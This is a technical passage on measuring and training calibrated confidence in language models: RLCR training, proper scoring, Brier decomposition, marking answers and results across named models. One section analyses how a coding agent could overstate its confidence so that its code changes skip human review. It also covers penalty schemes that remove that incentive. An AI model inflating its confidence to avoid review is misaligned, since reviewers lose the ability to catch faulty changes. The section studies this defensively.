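They compared RLCR with the same model trained for correctness alone, which stated a confidence only when prompted for one after its answer. This comparison is weak because that model was never trained to state confidences. A stronger baseline combined the correctness-trained model with a classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict which of the first model's answers were right. In the table, the combined score at n = 1 is the error rate plus the Brier score, with the number of possible answers treated as unlimited. The last three columns are averages over six other tests, from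 trivia to graduate-level science.

| | HotpotQA: error rate | Brier | Sum | Other tests: error rate | Brier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.603 | 0.53 | 1.13 | 0.467 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Correctness reward | 0.370 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.461 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Correctness reward + classifier | 0.370 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.461 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| RLCR | 0.379 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.438 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

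RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidences, fell from 0.37 with the correctness reward to 0.03. RLCR only tied with the classifier on the combined score there, but it did clearly better on the other tests and needs one model instead of two. Training for correctness alone made the combined score on those other tests slightly worse than before training, because the model became more overconfident and hardly more accurate.

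After training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the advantage on unfamiliar material was less clear. Accuracy on mathematics was again nearly the same, at 72.7 percent for RLCR and 72.9 percent for the correctness reward, while RLCR reduced the average gap from 0.26 to 0.10. On five tests outside mathematics, RLCR had a combined score of 0.77, about the same as the 0.76 for a classifier trained on the Brier score. A variant of RLCR that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty had the best Brier score on those tests, 0.24, but it was less accurate than plain RLCR (43.8 percent against 50.9) and had a worse combined score (0.80).

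The reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the written analysis of uncertainty for only a small part. When the researchers told the RLCR model on HotpotQA to leave out the analysis, the average gap rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and the responses became less than half as long. Asking the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis lowered its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. However, the RLCR model's average gap on the six other tests was 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

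Wu and colleagues tried to train with thresholds stated in the prompt, but this failed. They then arrived at the same reward by averaging marks evenly over all thresholds. Their other version, which uses the log-loss weight with cut-offs, also meets condition 3 because right and wrong answers receive the same reward at the lowest confidence.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when answers with confidence below a threshold are withheld, averaging over thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of the ratio rose by 0.806, against 0.207 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the small model's ratio grew about 2.2-fold and GPT-5's about 1.2-fold. This measure compares each model with its own unfiltered answers, so the small model could gain more and still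 be less accurate. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, which it was not specially trained for, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was right much less often, and a score combining calibration and accuracy would count those extra errors.

Wu and colleagues also found a strong alternative that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. One common training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will receive. When the reward is correctness, the critic learns to predict the probability of a right answer by minimising its Brier score. Since the critic doesn't write the answers, it can't improve its score by making them worse.

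### When the confidence decides whether the system may act

Even a safe reward can fail if the system gains something else from stating high confidence. Suppose a coding agent states its confidence that a code change is correct, and the change skips review if that confidence is at least 0.9. If training also rewards completing tasks without review, the agent gains by overstating its confidence.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, calculate when this happens. Let t be the threshold for approval, p the true probability of success and v the value of approval to the agent, measured on the scale of its Brier score. Overstating by just enough to reach the threshold costs (t − p)² in expected Brier score, so the agent gains by doing it whenever

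v > (t − p)².

With t = 0.9 and v = 0.1, this covers every task with a true probability between about 0.58 and 0.9. The agent would state 0.9 for all of them, so the reviewer would see none of the tasks where review would be most useful. If the chance of approval rises gradually with confidence, there is no threshold to aim for, but the agent still gains by overstating its confidence somewhat. For small v, the best overstatement is about v/2 times the rate at which the chance of approval rises with confidence.

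Their main theorem is that when the most valuable action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold, an agent has to give up one of three things: always choosing the most valuable action, stating its confidence honestly, or acting without review. An honest agent can, for example, send doubtful actions to a reviewer or replace them with safer, less valuable ones.

Detecting overstatement from results takes many outcomes. According to a bound in the paper, about 600 are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction, and halving the overstatement quadruples that number. In an experiment with 540 configurations, the researchers selected the best of several sampled responses and found support for all five of their hypotheses. This method shows which responses a reward favours, but a model in training might not learn to produce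 them.

An ordinary calibration check can miss an agent that overstates its confidence on some tasks to get them approved. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.8 chance of success, the other half are certain to succeed, and it states 0.9 for all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, because it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and every task passes the approval threshold. A strictly proper score does penalise this. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, stating 0.8 and 1 would lower the agent's average by 0.01. But if approval is worth more than that to the agent, the penalty won't change its behaviour.

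The combined score also assumes that stated confidence decides whether a user accepts an answer, and it still rewards honesty. In the model of Lovén and colleagues, approval can only benefit the agent. Under the combined score, the system also takes the full loss if an accepted answer is wrong, so acceptance is worth having only if the answer is likely enough to be right.

Kalai and colleagues' penalty marks would fix the coding agent's reward in the same way. At a threshold of 0.9, the agent would earn 1 point for a successful unreviewed change, lose 9 for a failed unreviewed change, and earn 0 for a reviewed change. If a change has a true success probability of 0.8, the agent loses 1 point on average by making it without review, so it does better by stating 0.8 and accepting the review. This works only if training uses the same threshold as the real reviewers and someone finds out which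 unreviewed changes failed.

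## Computing the score on a test set

To calculate the combined score, an evaluator needs an answer, a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for every question. The formulas take a few lines of code. Mistakes are more likely earlier, when the evaluator obtains the system's confidence and decides whether its answer is right.

### The procedure

1. Ask the system every question and record each answer with its confidence.
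2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Set the number of possible answers K, the weight n, and a smallest allowed error probability ε, which prevents infinite scores at n = 0.
4. Calculate the cost of each answer.
5. Average the costs.
6. Calculate an interval that shows how much the average could change with other questions.

The evaluator should choose the settings in step 3 before seeing any results, and n should reflect the users' rejection costs. In pseudocode, steps 3 to 5 are:

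```
M = 1 - 1/K                # if K is unlimited, M = 1
for each question i:
    if answer[i] is a refusal: c[i] = 0
    wrong = 0 if answer[i] is right, otherwise 1
    u = 1 - c[i]
    u = min(u, M)          # c below 1/K counts as 1/K
    u = max(u, eps)        # c above 1 - eps counts as 1 - eps
    if n == 0:
        s[i] = (u + wrong * ln(M/u)) / M
    else:
        s[i] = (u^(n+1) + wrong * (n+1)/n * (M^n - u^n)) / M^(n+1)
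score = average of s
```

If the user's γ is known, the fixed-cost score replaces both formulas. The researchers' public code, *callm* by erikernst4, calculates both kinds of score.

These five answers can serve as a check on an implementation. K is unlimited and ε is 0.001.

| Answer | Confidence | Cost at n = 1 | Cost at n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
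| Wrong | 0.6 | 1.360 | 1.316 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 1.998 | 6.909 |
| Refused | counts as 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | | 0.924 | 1.965 |

An evaluator who recalibrates the confidences before scoring them must fit the correction on questions other than the ones being scored. A correction fitted on the same questions would make the confidences look better than they will be on new ones. For their classifiers, Estienne and colleagues split the data into five parts and recalibrated each part with a correction fitted on the other four.

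### Confidence in a meaning, not a wording

Suppose a language model answers the question about the Suez Canal with "1869" 50 percent of the time, "It opened in 1869" 30 percent of the time and "1859" 20 percent of the time. If these frequencies match its chances of being right, its confidence in 1869 should be 0.8, but the exact string "1869" has probability only 0.5. A user with γ = 0.3 who sees 0.5 will reject the answer and incur a loss of 0.3, although accepting it would give an average loss of 0.2. Stating 0.5 instead of 0.8 adds 0.09 to the expected score at n = 1 and 0.117 at n = 0.

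The wording can even change which answer looks best. If the model writes "1859" with probability 0.4, "1869" with 0.35 and "It opened in 1869" with 0.25, the most probable string is the wrong year, but the most probable meaning is 1869, with probability 0.6. Estienne and colleagues derive the remedy from the costs. Because a wrong date does the same harm in any wording, the best answer is any wording of the most probable meaning, and the confidence is the probability of that meaning. Other researchers had already found by experiment that such confidences work better.

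Sampling is the direct way to estimate this probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes asking a model the same question several times, using a strong language model to reduce each response to a short answer, and counting how often each answer occurs. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines the ideal confidence as the probability of the most common meaning among the model's answers, and also marks that meaning as right or wrong.

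Sampling takes a lot of compute, and the resulting confidences are coarse. With ten samples, they can only be multiples of 0.1, and an answer that the model gives 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of appearing in all ten, which gives it a confidence of exactly 1. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists grouping answers by meaning as a separate source of error. The confidence is too high if the grouping program merges two different dates, and too low if it separates two wordings of the same date.

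### Three cheaper ways to get a confidence

Estienne and colleagues compared three methods that need at most two requests per question. They used the 455 trivia questions and MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions.

*Sequence probability* is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and then "69" a probability of 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. This is the probability of one wording, so it tends to be too low, especially for long answers.

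Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how large the understatement can be. On the trivia questions, the average gap between its sequence probabilities and its accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.182. Only 4.4 percent of its answers were wrong, and no confidence can exceed 1, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.044 of the gap and the rest is underconfidence. Different wordings are not the only cause, because the same reasoning shows underconfidence of at least 0.09 on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

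*The probability of "True"* comes from a second request, in which the evaluator shows the model the question and its answer, tells it to reply only "True" or "False", and reads the probability of "True". Because the model is judging whether the answer is correct, this probability concerns the answer's meaning. Like sequence probability, this method needs access to token probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) had only the 20 most probable tokens for its commercial model. If "True" is not among them, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the 20th.

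*A stated number* works with any service. Estienne and colleagues have the model write a short answer and a probability from 0 to 1 in one response. The longer prompt can also change the answers, which is why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's error rate depended on the method. An evaluator who wants to compare confidences for identical answers can ask for the number afterwards. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this by showing the model its full response and asking for a score from 0 to 100.

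The confidence numbers that models state are often uninformative, particularly from small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, given a minimal prompt, stated close to the maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Some evaluators let the model choose a phrase instead. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) includes a scale from "very low" to "very high". To compute the combined score, the evaluator needs a number for each phrase, and can use the share of answers given with that phrase that were right on a separate set of questions.

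The table counts the models, out of seven, for which each method had the best combined score.

| Method | Trivia, n = 0 | Trivia, n = 1 | MMLU, n = 0 | MMLU, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Probability of "True" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stated number | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sequence probability did best overall despite its fault, but it isn't a safe default. For Ministral-3-8B on the trivia questions, it scored 0.584 at n = 0, against 0.430 for the probability of "True". The probability of "True" was nearly useless on MMLU, where it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 49 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance.

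The researchers also turned off the models' internal reasoning wherever they could, so the results may differ for models that reason before answering. Earlier comparisons also disagree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that one study found stated numbers better calibrated, while another found token probabilities better on less common questions. It adds that which method appears better can depend on how the measurement is done, even when the answers stay the same. An evaluator should therefore try the methods on questions separate from the test set, and report the chosen method and prompt with the score, because the score reflects both the model and the method.

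### Marking the answers

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. For free text, someone has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, and mistakes in that judgment can change the score more than the choice of confidence method does.

Estienne and colleagues marked the same trivia answers in two ways. For the first, they automatically searched each response for any of the listed correct answers and, if none appeared, used Gemini 3 Flash to check whether the response meant the same as one of them. For the second, people judged the responses, after the researchers had removed questions with ambiguous wording, nonsense in the answer key, or answers that had changed over time, such as who a footballer's father-in-law was. Every system's response contained a listed answer on 256 of the 455 questions, so people had to review only the other 199.

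| | Automatic marks | Human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, error rate | 0.369 | 0.237 |
| Ministral-3-8B, n = 0, sequence probability | 0.644 | 0.584 |
| Ministral-3-8B, n = 0, probability of "True" | 0.800 | 0.430 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, error rate | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, n = 0, sequence probability | 0.329 | 0.278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, n = 0, stated number | 0.465 | 0.185 |

(The error rates are for the answers without a stated number.) Automatic marking counted about 60 more of Ministral's answers as wrong than human marking did. Ministral had the highest error rate of the seven models under automatic marking, but it had a lower error rate than both Qwen models under human marking. All seven models had higher error rates under automatic marking, so it was too strict, and stricter with some models than with others.

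The marks also changed which confidence method looked best at n = 0 for two of the seven models, both shown in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidences went from clearly worse than its sequence probabilities to clearly better. Only about 16 of its marks changed from wrong to right, but each wrong mark had added about 8 to the total penalty because the model had stated very high confidence in the answer. Marking therefore needs more care when n is low.

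Reviewing only the responses without a match saves work, but it misses wrong responses that happen to contain the right string, such as "not 1869 but 1859" when the correct answer is 1869. Checking a sample of the matches would show whether this happens often. It also seems wise to hide the confidence from the people who mark the answers, and to give identical answers from two systems the same mark.

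### Setting K

For multiple choice, K is the number of options. For free text, where nobody can list the possible answers, K is unlimited. Estienne and colleagues consider any K above 16 practically unlimited. However, at K = 16 and n = 1, the formula multiplies the error rate by 0.996 and the Brier score of the confidences by 1.14, so the score can still differ noticeably from the one for unlimited K when a system's confidences are poor.

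They also used unlimited K for MMLU, so their n = 1 scores equal the error rate plus the Brier score. This is still a proper score, but it adds users with γ above 0.75, who would accept any answer to a four-option question. The choice of K can change a ranking. With unlimited K, Qwen3.5 9B with stated numbers scores 0.441, ahead of GLM-4.6V-Flash with sequence probabilities at 0.446. With K = 4, the scores become about 0.58 and 0.56, provided no confidence was below 0.25, and GLM is ahead.

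On a test that mixes question types, using a different K for each type also puts the scores on different scales. At n = 1, a wrong answer with full confidence carries a penalty of 4 on a yes/no question and 2 on a free-text question. The evaluator can report the types separately or use unlimited K for all of them.

A system that states a confidence below 1/K should have chosen another option. As a safeguard, the pseudocode counts such a confidence as 1/K, so the answer scores 1, as in the researchers' code. The evaluator should keep these answers in the test and report how many there were.

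Without the safeguard, a system could sometimes lower its expected loss by deliberately choosing a wrong answer. With four options and n = 1, the bare formula gives a loss of 0.889 for a wrong answer with confidence 0, and a loss of 1 for an honest guess with confidence 0.25. A system that could rule out one option would then do better to choose that option with confidence 0 than to guess among the other three with confidence 1/3, which has an expected loss of 0.988.

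### A confidence of exactly 1

At n = 0, a single wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the average infinite. The limit ε prevents this, but the average then depends on ε. In the table of five answers, lowering ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the penalty for the confident error from 6.9 to 13.8 and the average from 1.97 to 3.35. At n = 1, the same change has almost no effect.

Estienne and colleagues' paper gives no value for ε, and neither does the README of their code. But their results imply that the code has some limit. Qwen3.5 4B, with stated numbers, scored 2.352 at n = 0 on the trivia questions, with 30.8 percent of its answers wrong. A right answer scores at most 1, so the wrong ones must have averaged at least 5.4. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 scores only 4.6, so the model must have stated confidences above 0.99 for some of its errors. Some of these were almost certainly 1.0,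 which would have made the score infinite without a limit.

To compare results with these published scores, an evaluator should use the same limit, which is in the code's metric file, callm/metrics/confidences.py. For a new test, a sensible ε is the lowest rejection cost that any real user might have. If nobody would reject an answer with a confidence of 0.995, ε can be 0.005. The evaluator should apply the same ε to every system and report it next to the score.

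### Refusals and questions without an answer

When the rejection cost is fixed, a bare "I don't know" scores γ, like any other rejection. In the ECUAS family with unlimited K, it counts as an answer with confidence 0 and so scores 1 at every n.

Refusing to answer never improves a system's score. At n = 1, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores 1 − p² on average, so a system that declines a question it would get right 60 percent of the time gets a worse score, 1 instead of 0.64. A system does better to give its best guess with a low confidence and let the user decide whether to reject it.

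The evaluator has to identify refusals before reading the confidence. A model may write "I don't know" with a sequence probability of 0.9. A program that treats this as an ordinary wrong answer will assign a penalty of 1.81 instead of 1 at n = 1, because it counts confidence in the refusal as confidence in a wrong answer.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, use another rule. Their test has 200 private questions with four options each, and they score 15 commercial models by the Brier score of their stated confidences. If a model refuses or gives an unreadable response, they pick an option at random and assign it a confidence of 0.25. They don't leave refusals out, because that would favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

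Under this rule a refusal has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that on average, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 69 percent of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.213. By the Brier score alone, a system that refused every question would rank above it. Under the combined score with K = 4, a random option with a confidence of 0.25 always scores exactly 1. Converted to n = 1, the published figures give Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.65, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at about 1.05, does worse than refusing everything. (The conversion again assumes that no confidence was below 0.25.)

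Systems sometimes refuse for reasons other than doubt. Many questions in this test asked for a particular word from a well-known book, and most of the refusals on them were about copyright. The user gets no answer either way, so both kinds of refusal should get the same penalty, but it helps to report the share of refusals separately. GPT-5 Nano's share was 18.7 percent.

Some questions have no answer, and saying so may be correct. For example, the answer key for "In what year did Napoleon open the Suez Canal?" should accept "he didn't". A system that gives this answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.01 at n = 1, like any other right answer, while "I don't know" still scores 1. Markers can easily confuse the two responses because neither names a year, but only "he didn't" tells the user that the question is faulty.

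ffrench-Constant and colleagues' "unknowable" questions are different. One asks what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. The kiosk did have a colour, so the key contains an ordinary answer, and a system without access to the fact should guess and state a confidence of about 0.25. The evaluator has to decide before the test which of these questions have "cannot be answered" as their right answer.

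### An interval for the difference between two systems

A different set of questions would have given a different average. The bootstrap estimates how different by drawing new test sets from the old one. To compare systems A and B on the same questions, the evaluator resamples the difference between their costs on each question:

```
for each question i: d[i] = sA[i] - sB[i]
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw N of the N questions at random, with replacement
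    record the average of d over the draw
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded averages
```

If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't settled which system is better at the chosen n.

The differences matter because both systems tend to fail on the same hard questions. If each system's costs have a standard deviation of 0.5 over 455 questions, and the correlation between the two systems is 0.8, the interval for the difference is about ±0.03. If the evaluator resampled each system separately, the interval would be about ±0.065, and a real difference of 0.05 would go undetected. Under the same assumptions, confirming the 0.006 difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's two confidence methods would take more than 10,000 questions, even with pairing. Estienne and colleagues give no intervals in their tables, so their close results are best read as ties.

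Repeating the test with the same questions measures how much the model's own randomness affects the score, but not how much the choice of questions does. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times and report the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.006 for Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score. Because three runs of the same 200 questions don't give 600 independent results, the evaluator should average the runs for each question first and then resample the 200 questions. If several questions concern the same text, the evaluator should resample them as a group.

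When n = 0, the interval can be too narrow, because the bootstrap can't include errors that didn't occur in the test. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer with confidence 1 once in 500 questions. A test of 455 questions has a 40 percent chance of containing no such error. With ε at 0.000001, these errors would add 0.028 to the system's long-run score, but if the test contained none, neither the average nor the interval would include that addition.

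## Reading the result: error, calibration and discrimination

A developer can't tell from a combined score of 0.476 whether to work on the answers or on the confidences. At n = 1 with unlimited K, the score is the error rate plus the Brier score of the confidences, and the Brier score splits into terms for calibration and discrimination.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the split in 1973. To follow it, put all answers with the same stated confidence c into one group, and let a be the share of that group that is right. The group's average Brier score is

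(c − a)² + a(1 − a),

which is the earlier formula for the expected Brier score with a in place of p. The second term is zero if the group's answers are all right or all wrong, and largest if half of them are right.

Now average over all groups, weighting each by its share of the answers. The average of (c − a)² is the *miscalibration*. The average of a(1 − a) equals e(1 − e) minus the average squared distance between a and 1 − e, the share of all answers that are right. This squared distance is the *discrimination* term. It is zero if every group is right equally often, and it reaches its maximum, e(1 − e), if every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the algebra step by step. The result is

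score = e + e(1 − e) + miscalibration − discrimination.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence. The last two columns show each group's squared distance multiplied by its share of the answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0 |
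| 0.60 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.070 |

The error rate is 0.30, so e(1 − e) is 0.21 and the score is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.036 − 0.070 = 0.476. Most of the miscalibration comes from the 20 least certain answers. If the system stated 0.20 for them instead of 0.60, the score would fall to 0.444.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the discrimination term ignores direction. A system that gives a confidence of 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one gets the maximum discrimination. Its miscalibration is 1, so its score is a very poor 1 + e. An evaluator should therefore check that the share of right answers rises with the stated confidence.

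### Three reference points

The split gives the scores of three imaginary systems with the same error rate.

| Confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score | Score if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | e(1 − e) | e | 0.250 |
| 1 − e every time | 0 | 0 | 2e − e² | 0.438 |
| 1 every time | e² | 0 | 2e | 0.500 |

The first system assigns full confidence to its correct answers and zero confidence to its wrong ones, and no system with the same error rate can score better. The second assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so its confidences don't help users separate correct answers from wrong ones. The third assigns every answer 100% confidence, so its users accept them all.

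A score below 2e − e² means that discrimination outweighs miscalibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the same test to decide whether a forecast is useful. A score above 2e means that users with rejection costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 would do better on average by ignoring the confidences and accepting every answer.

To compare systems with different error rates, it helps to calculate what share of the distance from 2e − e² down to e each system has covered. This share is the discrimination minus the miscalibration, divided by e(1 − e). Forecasters call it the Brier skill score.

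### The trivia and exam results

The table applies the reference points to some of the TriviaQA results of Estienne and colleagues, with human marking.

| Model and source of confidence | e | 2e − e² | 2e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, sequence probability | 0.251 | 0.439 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, sequence probability | 0.119 | 0.224 | 0.238 | 0.182 |
| Ministral-3-8B, sequence probability | 0.237 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.471 |
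| Ministral-3-8B, probability of "True" | 0.237 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated number | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequence probability | 0.044 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.136 |

Qwen3.5 9B's confidences provide about 30 percent of the improvement that perfect knowledge of its errors would, and better calibration would improve the score further. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of answers, is 0.164. Miscalibration is the average of the squares of those gaps, so it must be at least 0.164², or about 0.027. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the score to about 0.355 or less.

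Gemini 2.5 Pro with stated numbers has the best score of all 21 combinations of model and method, thanks to its accurate answers rather than its confidences. Its score of 0.073 is almost the same as the 0.074 it would get by claiming certainty every time, and after rounding it equals the score for a constant honest confidence. The stated numbers contain some information, since a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one 78 percent of the time. But with only about 17 errors in 455 answers, good confidences could improve the score only a little.

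With sequence probability, the same model scores 0.136, much worse than if every confidence had been 1. Replacing every confidence with the model's accuracy, 0.956, would lower the score to 2e − e², or 0.086. The model's miscalibration must therefore be at least the difference, 0.050. Across the whole test, 13 of the 21 combinations scored better than they would have with every confidence set to their accuracy. Only two, both from Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored worse than they would have with every confidence set to 1.

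Two results on the MMLU exam questions show opposite problems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own answers "True" or "False", its error rate was 0.087 and its score was 0.174, exactly twice as much, which is the score it would have received if it had claimed certainty every time. Qwen3.5 4B with sequence probability had an error rate of 0.265 and a score of 0.411, well below the 0.460 for a constant honest confidence. Its average calibration gap was only 0.030, so recalibration would gain little, and errors account for most of the score.

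These models predate today's frontier models and mostly ran without internal reasoning, so the results illustrate the method better than they measure what current systems can do.

### Newer models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six newer models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. The models had to search the folder, which also contained many irrelevant documents, and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Sánchez published the number of answers, the accuracy and the average confidence for each of up to four confidence bands, which is enough to estimate the split. The table shows four of the models.

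| | e | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score | 2e − e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.211 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.406 | 0.378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.195 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.337 | 0.352 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.272 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.472 | 0.470 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.260 | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.404 | 0.453 |

(The figures leave out answers without a numerical confidence, four from Fable and nine from Gemini. All of them were wrong, so both models look slightly better than they were.)

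Qwen3.8-Max made about five more errors per 100 answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet their scores are practically equal. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 percent for 118 of its 123 answers, and 81 percent of those were right. Qwen3.8-Max stated confidences across the whole scale, and all ten of its answers with a confidence below 60 percent were wrong. Perfect recalibration would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead, at 0.362 against 0.372 for Qwen3.8-Max.

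The marking was too strict, which probably exaggerated both the errors and the overconfidence. Sánchez's program marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a date or an amount in an unlisted format. Across the six models, 72 percent of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but this fell to about 50 percent after a provisional re-marking.

The split also explains a tie in the results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103. Opus got 24 percent of the questions wrong and Gemini 17.3 percent. There was therefore more uncertainty about which of Opus's answers were right, and its confidences removed 44 percent of that uncertainty, against 28 percent for Gemini. Gemini still has the better combined score, 0.276 against 0.343 with unlimited K, because it made fewer errors.

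### Why small samples exaggerate both terms

On a small test set, chance inflates both the miscalibration and the discrimination. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated and states 0.8 for ten answers. Seven or nine may well be right instead of eight, and the calculation counts the difference as miscalibration. Chance also makes accuracy vary more between confidence levels, which counts as discrimination. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) reports this bias, citing earlier work by Bröcker, and adds that it grows with the number of distinct confidences. The total score is hardly affected, because the two errors nearly cancel.

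For the Brier score, each group adds about a(1 − a)/N to the measured miscalibration, where N is the number of answers in the whole test. With 100 answers in ten groups and an average a(1 − a) of 0.15, a perfectly calibrated system would appear to have a miscalibration of 0.015.

In Sánchez's test, chance would add about 0.004 to Claude Fable 5's miscalibration if all its answers were independent. If the three attempts at each question always agreed, the test would amount to only about 40 independent answers, and chance would add about 0.012. The measured value is 0.017, so most of it could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.044 is too large to explain this way.

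Using fewer groups reduces the bias, but the calculation misses any discrimination within a wide group, such as one covering all confidences from 0.6 to 0.9. The terms also no longer add up exactly to the score. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes an alternative called CORP, in which an algorithm merges neighbouring groups until the share of right answers never falls as confidence rises. The evaluator doesn't have to choose the groups, but chance still inflates both terms.

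A more direct check is to fit a recalibration on some of the questions and score it on the others. If the score barely improves, miscalibration was not the main problem.

### What to fix first

When miscalibration is large, recalibration is the easiest remedy. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several sources of confidence for Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters. They used 10,705 questions, nearly all with a passage containing the answer, and the model got about 19 percent wrong. They recalibrated with Platt scaling, which converts each confidence to log-odds, multiplies it by one fitted number, adds another and converts it back. They fitted these two numbers on answers other than the ones being scored. The scores below are the error rate plus the published Brier score.

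| Source of confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Average token probability | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Model judging its answer in a second request | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Number stated with the answer | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

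The classifier and the stated number had the same score before recalibration. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its confidences were too low. The stated numbers were close to the model's overall accuracy, so they were fairly well calibrated but gave little information about any particular answer. Recalibration changes the values of the confidences but not their order, so it made the classifier the best of the four and did not improve the stated number.

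As Moon found, a correction fitted on one kind of question may not suit another. When the Gemma classifier originally gave an answer a confidence of at least 0.5, the answer was right 95 percent of the time on the 10,705 questions, but only 88 percent on six other sets. The questions used for recalibration should therefore resemble the ones users will ask.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of miscalibration. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and gave a probability of success for each. The probabilities averaged 0.617, but the success rate was 0.103. Although these are forecasts made before the work rather than confidences in finished answers, the Brier score splits in the same way. It was 0.351, of which miscalibration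 contributed at least 0.26, the square of the difference between the average forecast and the success rate. Forecasting 0.103 every time would have scored 0.092, but it would not have helped anyone decide which conjecture to try first.

When discrimination is weak, the system needs a better confidence signal. A low calibration error can hide this problem, especially if nearly all answers are wrong. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, a verifier accepted 2.3 percent of the proofs from one configuration of Claude Opus 4.8, and the calibration error was 2 percentage points. The model could get an error that low by giving every proof a confidence of about 2 percent, which would not help find the few accepted ones.

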